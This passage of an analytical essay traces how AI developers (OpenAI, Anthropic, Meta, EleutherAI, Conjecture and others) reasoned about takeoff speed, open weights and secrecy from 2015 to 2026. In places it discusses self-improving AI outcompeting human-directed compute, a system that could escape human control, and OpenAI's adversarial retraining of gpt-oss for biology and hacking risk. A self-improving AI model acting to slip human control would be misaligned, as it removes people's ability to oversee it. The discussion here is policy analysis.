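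Nobody has measured how much more valuable time during takeoff is than time before it. One commenter on the reconstruction guessed that pressing on instead of pausing loses six months before takeoff and gains three months during it, which is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research. If OpenAI really had deprived researchers of twelve years before takeoff, it would need to lengthen takeoff by more than 1.2 years to make up for it if later time is ten times as valuable, but by more than six years if it is only twice as valuable.

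Safety researchers told Alexander that existing models already kept them busy. More advanced models would probably have helped somewhat, but they would have preferred to understand the current generation first. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. This is informal evidence from a few conversations, but it suggests that getting stronger models sooner is less valuable once researchers have plenty to study.

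Alexander's best objection is that OpenAI released its systems too quickly for society to adapt. A developer that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and announced GPT-4 in March. Helping society prepare is a reason to release systems step by step, but not to release them this quickly. To defend its speed, OpenAI would have to rely on the overhang or on competition from less careful developers.

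Even the overhang gives a company only limited control over takeoff speed, which depends mostly on the technology. A commenter who made this point on the reconstruction still favored acceleration, and illustrated why with made-up chances of human survival. In the commenter's example, acceleration lowers the chance from 1 percent to zero if takeoff is fast and safety is hard, but raises it from 5 percent to 50 percent if overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky. If both scenarios are equally likely, the average chance is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it.

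The result depends heavily on assuming that the first world is nearly hopeless anyway. If people there had better than a 45 percent chance without acceleration, the same calculation would favor going slowly. Yudkowsky and Altman could therefore disagree about early release even if they gave a fast takeoff the same probability.

### Rivals, investment and chips

One argument for moving fast is that a careful developer should keep its lead while its models are still harmless and use it for Bostrom's pause, when dangerous systems are close. This requires a lasting lead, which Alexander doubted OpenAI had. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's GPT models within months of their release, and small startups produced rivals to its image generator, DALL-E, within months too.

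Releasing a product can help competitors even if its maker publishes nothing about how it works. Discussing future systems with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that when one company releases a new kind of AI, the others won't know how to build it, but they will know "that something different is possible, and that is information" (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). They will then try to work out how it was done.

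In the forum discussion of Altman's essay, a commenter argued that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race, shortening timelines but making coordination harder. Altman had expected easier coordination to be one of the benefits of short timelines. OpenAI shared some of the commenter's concern, since it had asked forecasters how to keep GPT-4 from speeding up the race. Another commenter pointed out that this caution is hard to reconcile with wanting AGI to come soon.

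It is hard to say how much of the acceleration the release caused. Well-funded laboratories had already learned what to build from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and a competitor might have released a popular chatbot if OpenAI had not. But the conditions that were supposed to make early coordination easy did not last. By early 2025, OpenAI's leaders were answering questions about competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in a public session on Reddit.

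Altman's chip plans seem to conflict more directly with the overhang argument. He was seeking investment in chip manufacturing on a scale that Windows Central put at $7 trillion and 36 semiconductor plants. In February 2024, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy* objected that someone who feared too much computing power should not try to create more.

One could reply that an overhang consists of idle hardware, and OpenAI meant to use its chips at once. One writer discussing the chip plans considered a similar idea, that anything that speeds up AI makes takeoff slower by starting it earlier. This would be true if takeoff had to end on a fixed date, but the writer answered that the date isn't fixed and that more chips could make it come sooner.

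The example above supports that answer. If hardware doubles every six months and developers use all of it, there is never an overhang, but takeoff lasts two years instead of four. Chips that serve customers can also become a kind of overhang, because once AI can do AI research, a company could switch those chips from answering the public's questions to running thousands of automated researchers. So the contradiction is real unless the extra chips arrive well before human-level AI and hardware growth then slows down.

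Altman has since justified the spending in other ways. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) acknowledged that it looked strange to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". He attributed the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity and did not mention overhang. In July, he said in an interview that OpenAI had seriously underestimated how much computing power it would need, according to a summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*.

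### Safe Superintelligence and Sutskever's change of mind

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned the opposite of iterative deployment. Its stated goal was a "straight shot" to superintelligence, which the Marketing AI Institute took to mean working in secret for years and releasing only a final, safe product. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the company had raised $3 billion by late 2025, and outsiders knew little else about it.

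In that interview with Patel, Sutskever defended the plan as protection from market competition, which he called a rat race that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. This reason applies at any takeoff speed. The plan also let Safe Superintelligence devote more of its hardware and staff to research than its size suggested, because it had no customers to serve. The company gave up revenue, and when Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself".

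But he had begun to doubt the plan. He said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", because people find it very hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet. He thought this was true even of most people who work on AI. Reading an essay about a powerful AI is very different from watching one at work. He predicted that as AI became visibly powerful, companies would grow much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would collaborate on it, and governments and the public would want to act. These responses depend on people seeing the AI early enough.

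Sutskever had changed his mind about how people learn, but he didn't say that he now expected a slower takeoff. He expected AI to learn as well as a human, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, which is a forecast about timelines. He also thought broad deployment might bring very rapid economic growth. In 2016 he had worried about what an unscrupulous developer could do with shared science. He still kept his science private in 2025, when he declined to explain his ideas about why people learn so much better than current models, saying that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

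His company's policy had changed less than his opinion. He said only that his new view "may back-propagate" into its plans. He also said that even the original plan included a gradual release. The first product might resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after starting it. That would make the release gradual, but the public would first encounter the system when it could already learn faster than people do. They would have much less time to prepare than they get from OpenAI's sequence of weaker models.

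Patel's better-known argument for early release was that aircraft and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason for superhuman AI to be different. The method works for aircraft because the world survives each crash, and it would work for AI as long as early failures are equally limited. The argument therefore supports releasing weak systems, but it is a poor reason to release the first system that could escape human control.

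### OpenAI's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

At the Reddit session in early 2025, Altman said that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. OpenAI wrote in its March 2025 post on safety and alignment that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

These statements are compatible, since progress can be both continuous and fast, as in Davidson's forecast. But continuity alone doesn't support Altman's 2023 argument, because he valued a slow takeoff for the time it would provide. In the March post, OpenAI already allowed for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

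Altman's forecasts became more dramatic in mid-2025, when he wrote in an essay that "the takeoff has started", according to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described two views without choosing between them. Either AI would spread like earlier technologies and society would have a chance to adapt, or superintelligence would arrive at a speed humanity had never seen. OpenAI doubted that ordinary regulation could do much in the second case. It also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

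OpenAI still called iterative deployment one of its best decisions ever in its tenth-anniversary post, *Ten years*, and said the strategy had become the industry standard. In *Our principles*, Altman called the old worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to the strategy. He now wanted to extend the strategy to what he called resilience, for example by using AI to secure important software before attackers could exploit it. He wrote that society and technology evolve together, "and that requires time." He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

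By July 2026, Altman was describing the present as a singularity, with exponential growth and no single turning point. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moved, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI also withheld some of its models from the public that year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, at the end of November, Altman and Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

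A week later Altman told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Limits on its speed and extent seemed more important to him than a rule that laboratories must release models to the public before using them for automated research (Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

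Altman therefore kept his belief in continuous progress but lost his confidence that takeoff would be slow. In 2023 he had hoped that building AI soon would make takeoff slower, though he already thought developers might need to slow down together at critical moments. By late 2026 he was asking for explicit limits on takeoff speed. Meanwhile OpenAI kept praising iterative deployment, which suggests that the strategy never depended much on his forecast. Iterative deployment also brought in customers and taught OpenAI about misuse, and both are useful to a company however fast takeoff happens.

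## Did those who released model weights reject a sudden takeoff?

Developers keep control of their models under iterative deployment but permanently lose it when they publish the weights. Alexander had argued that openness makes sense if AI advances slowly through the range of human intelligence, so one might expect the developers who released weights to be those who anticipated a gradual takeoff.

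Some who released model weights rejected the idea, including Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who flatly denied that a sudden takeoff would happen. But the volunteers of EleutherAI released models partly because they feared what larger ones might do, and Mark Zuckerberg based his 2026 case for openness on the danger that a self-improving AI could overtake everyone else.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing large models

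EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. By early 2022 it had released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, each the largest publicly available English model of its type when it came out. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, answered concerns about misuse in a post on the group's blog, as InfoQ (2021) reported. EleutherAI called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, perhaps the most important. It thought the first AI to transform the world might be a scaled-up transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with no radically new ideas. If so, researchers could learn about that future system by studying present ones, but they would need the weights for much of this work. They would also need large models, because some of the abilities worth studying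 don't appear in small ones.

EleutherAI was confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It saw a chance to do safety research before larger models became dangerous.

EleutherAI did not forecast the speed of takeoff. It said it was very unclear whether and when larger models would become far more dangerous, and that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3. It therefore took the possibility of a sudden jump in capability seriously, and dealt with it by releasing only models smaller than those others had already tried. This is reasonable whether takeoff is fast or gradual. The weakness is that GPT-3's record only showed what people could do through an API that OpenAI monitored, and people can do more with a copy they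 can retrain.

EleutherAI also argued that withholding a model would achieve very little. It believed the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99 percent of the damage by showing how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI had estimated that it would be six months ahead of anyone who copied it, at best, and EleutherAI could name six comparable projects, including PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0 in China. Leahy told VentureBeat that such models would become cheap and common whether or not EleutherAI released one. He thought the group could have the most influence by making them available to academics and others with few resources.

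The post's claim about bad actors is less convincing. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of them would cause more than 99 percent of the harm, and concluded that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. This follows only if the most dangerous people are also rich or skilled enough to train a model themselves. Goertzel and Pitt, by contrast, were reassured that terrorists can seldom turn published research into a working system, but releasing trained weights saves them much of that work.

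### Leahy's move to secrecy

In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, which works on AI safety. That July it published its secrecy rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Conjecture used "infohazard" to mean information that would bring AGI closer if it spread.

Conjecture's staff must not reveal code or techniques that train networks faster, or a theory that could lead to such techniques. They also must not let outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique to speed up training, because that would draw attention to it. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts as a secret, and only people on a written list may discuss it. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano as trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaks a secret on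 purpose, including an executive, loses their job.

Conjecture used a simple calculation to explain why it kept secrets from most of its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. That falls to 21 percent if each person's chance is 95 percent, and to 4 percent if it is 90 percent.

The policy was only a partial reversal. Leahy thought at both organizations that the danger lay in publishing new ideas, which is why he considered the GPT-3 paper so harmful. EleutherAI had copied an existing type of model, whereas Conjecture expected its research to produce new ideas. But Leahy also became less willing to release models, and said that Conjecture would not publish them by default.

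Conjecture gave timelines and competition as its reasons and did not mention takeoff speed. It believed that AGI was not many years away and that other developers were racing towards it and paying little attention to safety-minded organizations. Believing AGI was close made Conjecture more careful, although Soares had reasoned in MIRI's nondisclosure policy that a leak matters less if AGI is close. The two organizations had different secrets in mind. A rival would need years to develop a theory like MIRI's, but could immediately use the kind of trick for faster training that concerned Conjecture.

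Secrecy also suited Conjecture as a company with investors. But Conjecture admitted that the policy made research harder, writing that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot". It later said that many organizations had expressed support for the policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one.

### LeCun and Zuckerberg on gradual progress

LeCun explained in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman why he rejected a sudden takeoff. He thought human-level AI would require several abilities that language models lacked, such as learning how the world works from video, remembering, and planning in several stages. He expected researchers to develop these at different times, so nobody would discover a single secret and switch on an AGI. They would first build systems about as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, adding guardrails along the way. Since many groups would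 be doing this at once, well-behaved AIs could restrain one that went wrong.

This is a good argument that human-level AI will arrive gradually, but a weaker one about takeoff, which begins once AI reaches that level. Someone could expect decades of piecemeal work on memory and planning and still think the finished system would improve itself within weeks. LeCun's idea that AIs would police one another does address what happens after that point, but it depends on no AI getting far ahead of the rest.

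LeCun had another reason not to worry about AI. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals. If they are right, even a sudden takeoff would not necessarily be dangerous.

Zuckerberg, who decided what Meta released, held a similar view of takeoff. He told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that physical constraints such as energy supply made a runaway improvement in AI unlikely, and that people would have time to get used to the technology. That July he published an open letter in favor of open-source AI alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest model had 405 billion parameters.

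In the letter, he separated accidental harm from deliberate harm. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people could examine them. As for deliberate harm, he thought governments and large institutions could keep bad actors in check as long as everyone had similar models, because the institutions would have more computing power. In 2016, Sutskever had feared the reverse, that unscrupulous people would have the hardware.

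Zuckerberg spoke openly about Meta's commercial reasons for releasing Llama. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, quotes him as writing that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as it would for a company that sells access to its models. He also did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's rules. But he allowed for an exception, saying on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to release the model if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

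### Meta's retreat and return

A year later Zuckerberg seemed ready to use the exception. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly for now. He added that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta did then close a major model, though nobody called it superintelligent. It announced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. Llama had disappointed Silicon Valley, and The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* describes how Meta hired a new research team and began to favor proprietary models that it could charge for. Once Meta wanted to sell access, Zuckerberg's remark about revenue no longer applied.

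He returned to openness on 10 August 2026 in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. By then he took recursive self-improvement much more seriously. He wrote that any laboratory that did not give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself would fall behind. Such an AI might get a hundred or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's hardware.

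That fraction could be slightly less than 1 percent. If one developer controls a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it 100 times as efficiently as the others, it matches the rest combined when 100*s* = 1 − *s*, which gives *s* = 1/101.

Someone with Alexander's 2015 views would take this as a reason for secrecy, but Zuckerberg took it as a reason to spread AI as widely as possible. He does not believe a single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, since people's values conflict. He therefore wants many AIs with different owners to check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves".

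To keep people in control, he proposed that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while people direct the "significant majority" of it. His own figures suggest this would not be enough. If people direct 90 percent of the world's computing power and self-improving AI uses the other 10 percent 100 times as efficiently, the AI has about eleven times as much effective computing power as everyone else.

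The proposal works only if the improvements spread quickly to the other 90 percent. Zuckerberg may expect this, because he wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, much as Hanson had argued in 2008. Releasing the weights of each improved model would help the improvements spread. But he promised only that Meta would release "some" models, and he considered even a two-month lead incredibly valuable. If an AI can improve a hundredfold in less than two months, copying may be too slow.

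Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical. Meta still acted on it. On the same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. In October it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in its own framework. The license restricts commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free.

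| Date | Zuckerberg's view of takeoff | Meta's main releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A runaway is unlikely, and people will have time to adjust | Open weights for Llama 3.1 |
| July 2025 | AI has begun to improve itself, slowly | None with the statement, which advised more care |
| April 2026 | No new statement | Muse Spark, closed |
| August to October 2026 | A self-improving AI could outweigh everyone else | Open weights for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open |

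Between 2024 and 2026, Zuckerberg came to think a sudden takeoff was more plausible, while Meta went from open to closed and back. His change of mind could explain why Meta closed its models, but it could explain the return to openness only if he also changed his mind about whether openness makes a sudden takeoff safer. The 2026 essay suggests he now thinks openness does make it safer, though part of his reasoning, the wish to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, goes back to 2024.

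Commercial interest explains both switches more easily. Meta closed its best model when it hoped to sell access. By the time it returned to releasing weights, its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), and a company in second or third place loses less by giving its models away. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum, reassure investors and gain a political argument for support from users and the government.

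Zuckerberg gave up some control over releases. He wrote that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. This might one day lead Meta to withhold a model it had business reasons to release.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Altman's position in early 2025 is hard to reconcile with the idea that people release weights because they expect a gradual takeoff. In the Reddit session where he said that a fast takeoff had become more plausible to him, he also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing strategy was not the company's highest priority. DeepSeek had released the weights of its reasoning model R1 less than two weeks earlier.

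In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its own release of model weights to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back after releasing them. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could use them commercially. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

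In the main test, OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker might and retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve computer security challenges. They then compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk, and with the best open models from other developers.

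The retrained model did worse than o3. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but OpenAI judged that releasing it would not substantially advance what people could already do with open weights. EleutherAI had similarly compared its release with what already existed. A weakness of this reasoning is that each developer can justify a release by comparing it with the previous one, and many small advances may add up to a large one.

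OpenAI's framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. The company tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss for this and found it below the threshold, but it made deliberately harmful versions only to test the risks in biology and hacking. It seems to have worried much more about outsiders misusing the model than about them starting a takeoff with it. That was sensible, since gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, which the company released two days later while keeping its weights private.

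The think tank CFG objects that decisions about releasing weights rest entirely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards. It adds that retraining a model to misbehave takes little money or expertise, and that thousands of modified models without safeguards are already on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

### DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon

Other developers have hardly mentioned takeoff when explaining their open releases. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He considered his team's accumulated skill the real advantage. He also saw publishing as a matter of culture and honor, and as a way to attract talented people, a motive OpenAI's founders had discussed in 2015. He thought AGI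 might be two, five or ten years away, but didn't say how quickly it would improve afterwards.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, rejected the idea of AGI altogether. He told *The New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, The Next Web reported. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model that December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. Competition with China would be a reason to release weights at any takeoff speed.

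Not every Chinese developer has released the weights of its strongest model. Alibaba, which had released many of its Qwen models, kept the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max, private in September 2025 and sold access instead, without citing any fear of takeoff.

Nathan Lambert, an American advocate of open models, predicts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI research but that friction will slow the process down. He argues that as a developer adds computing power and AI agents, a larger share of the work will be wasted or repeated. He expects that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Like LeCun, he supports openness and expects gradual progress, as Alexander's argument would suggest.

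### The 2026 dispute over open weights and self-improvement

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software that supports most of the internet.

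Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never advocated a ban. He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States. He thought it irrelevant whether such a model had open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security ministry. He preferred to restrict the sale of chips, because China cannot train the most powerful models without them. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its rivals' free ones hurt its business, but a ban on using them would have helped its business more than the policies he proposed.

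Alexander had become neutral about open weights by August. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he had opposed OpenAI's original plan because people did not yet know how much training and computing power would matter. He had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. In 2026, however, people who had a model's weights could use it but not improve on it. He changed his position because he no longer assumed that Dr. Amoral already owned the supercomputer, and his forecast of takeoff speed had little to do with it.

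He also noted that open models were about six months behind the best closed ones. If developers learned to control their closed models, those models would have six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare for them. He was more worried about hackers and terrorists, but expected a small disaster to lead to a ban before a large disaster could happen.

Alexander acknowledged that this expectation depends on the pace of progress. Suppose AI makes bioterrorists twice as effective today and their effectiveness then doubles every month, reaching a thousand times the original level in about nine months. If terrorists attempt an attack once every two years on average (both rates are invented), there is roughly a 70 percent chance that no attempt will occur in those nine months to serve as a warning. Alexander thought this outcome less likely, because he expected AI to make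 attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and expected hacking alone to alarm people in time.

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, published in November, danielms (2026) applies the argument about computing power to recursive self-improvement. The writer, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, considers self-improving AI the greatest danger and wants governments to stop frontier development. But danielms argues that current open models are not capable enough to improve themselves, and that smaller developers who download them lack the enormous computing power that AI research and training require. The leading laboratories have both the hardware and much better internal models. So someone can expect a dangerous, fast takeoff and still see no urgent reason to ban open weights.

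Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, had gone further in June, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He suggested that anyone who wanted to slow self-improvement should bar the laboratory with the best model from using it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was. This is a mistake, because the rule would stop one developer from pulling ahead, but another well-equipped laboratory could use the best model to build a better one. Howard himself didn't want to slow self-improvement. He wanted to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

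Opponents reply that open weights become more important if the leading laboratories slow down. If those laboratories stopped today and open developers continued at the same pace, a six-month gap would disappear in six months. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes the slowdown branch of AI 2027, a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, on these grounds. In that branch, careful developers give the public superintelligent AI in mid-2028, but the forecast leaves out what people have been doing with open models in the meantime. The essay questions how the world would get that far without engineered viruses or assassinations by drone.

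A ban on frontier development could also cover open developers, which would prevent them from catching up by training new models. But it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Those people would keep the capabilities the models had when the ban began, and could still find better ways to use them.

Computing power is also a barrier only while AI research remains expensive. If Zuckerberg is right that a self-improving AI could get a hundred times as much from each gigawatt, work that now needs a one-gigawatt data center would need only ten megawatts. Many more groups could afford that, provided they learned how to do it. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, already saves computing power, and Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Alexander and danielms worried less about open models because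 computing power was an obstacle. A method that made training cheap would remove that obstacle, so anyone who fears a sudden takeoff has more reason to worry about methods than about weights.

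## What did Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold back before mid-2026, and why?

Several of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, which published its methods. At Anthropic they generally kept such methods private. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had usually published its research. According to Sifted, it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford. By 2025 some of its scientists were complaining that they could no longer publish freely.

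### Anthropic's early secrecy

Anthropic's clearest early statement of its policy is *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI announced GPT-4. It defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems better at tasks of any kind, such as finding more efficient ways to train language models. Anthropic generally did not publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It was also careful about demonstrating new abilities, even when it published no paper about them. As Sutskever later pointed out, a demonstration can show rivals that something is possible.

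Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, at least five months after Anthropic trained Claude, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot of this kind. However, Anthropic published its explanation about a year after it decided to hold Claude back, when it had a product to promote.

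The decision implies a rule that a careful developer may release a model once others have released one nearly as good. Rivals learn little from such a release, but it can still intensify the race, because a strong second-place company shortens the lead that the front-runner needs for Bostrom's pause.

### What Anthropic expected in 2023

Anthropic expected rapid progress because the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. Its founders had also helped establish scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with size and training data. Anthropic guessed that computing power would grow about a thousandfold over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year, which was slower than before. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much computing power, and many at Anthropic felt that an even larger step could bring human-level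 performance on most tasks. They put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 percent.

This is a forecast about timelines. Anthropic did not predict a sudden takeoff or estimate how long a takeoff would last. It wrote that using advanced AI in AI research "could make this transition especially swift", and it already saw the beginnings of such use in models that write code. It would have preferred the transition to take "centuries rather than years or decades", which suggests it expected years or decades. A takeoff that long would be gradual, but Anthropic did not distinguish the period before human-level AI from the period after it.

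Anthropic did expect some abrupt changes. Large models can behave differently from small ones in ways nobody predicted, and Anthropic thought its most serious safety concerns might arise only in systems near human level. It thought AI safety might be an essentially unsolvable problem, and warned that the signs of this might be sudden and hard to spot. In that case, it wrote, its role would be to sound the alarm and perhaps to work toward halting AI progress. It also admitted that its picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded", though it considered that picture more likely right than wrong.

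Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy was therefore that it did not want to speed up AI. This is Alexander's worry about burning timeline, which someone could share whether they expected takeoff to last a week or thirty years.

### Safety research, closed weights and a product

Anthropic argued that it had to build large models itself because some safety methods work only on large models, and because researchers who study a model's inner workings need more access than a paying customer gets. EleutherAI had used nearly the same argument to justify releasing weights to everyone. Anthropic did not release Claude's weights and did the research in-house, so outsiders could not study Claude with the access Anthropic considered necessary.

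In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open models or monitor their use. He also doubted that wide access would help defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to organize. These arguments concern misuse and do not depend on takeoff speed.

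The same policy suits Anthropic's business. Companies with closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinize open ones more closely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found the companies missing from the industry's letter on open weights more interesting than those that had signed. But The Next Web reported that Amodei had objected for years that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so his argument predates the letter.

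Anthropic published its safety research to spread safe ways of training powerful AI, and acknowledged that much of this research was also commercially valuable. It counted Constitutional AI, its method of training a model partly on an AI's judgments, guided by written principles, as safety research. But it also gave the method as an early example of AI speeding up AI development, because the method needs less human feedback. Anthropic shared the method even though it recognized this effect, whereas MIRI had kept its research private partly because it couldn't tell which safety ideas would speed up AI development.

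### The charge that Anthropic sped up the race

In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on "Core views", Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives. Its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, so a claim that they would resist needed more justification. Matuschak also asked how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, and why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety research. Other critics have since said that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe it would release only second-best models, and that the company later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as frontier advances without clearly admitting a change of policy.

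In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the best. It hoped to influence other developers by example. If safety research also made models more useful, those developers would have a commercial reason to invest in it. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to safety standards for its most capable models and to let an outside organization evaluate those models. In a later passage quoted by the online commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic called its strategy "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

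The bet succeeds only if rivals imitate Anthropic's caution more than they respond to its competition. Three years later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview called it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems rapidly without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. This suggests that Anthropic's example had not been enough, but it does not show that the company made matters worse, since OpenAI and Google would have raced each other without it.

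### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos through a leak in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would provide the model only to organizations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for input and $125 per million for output.

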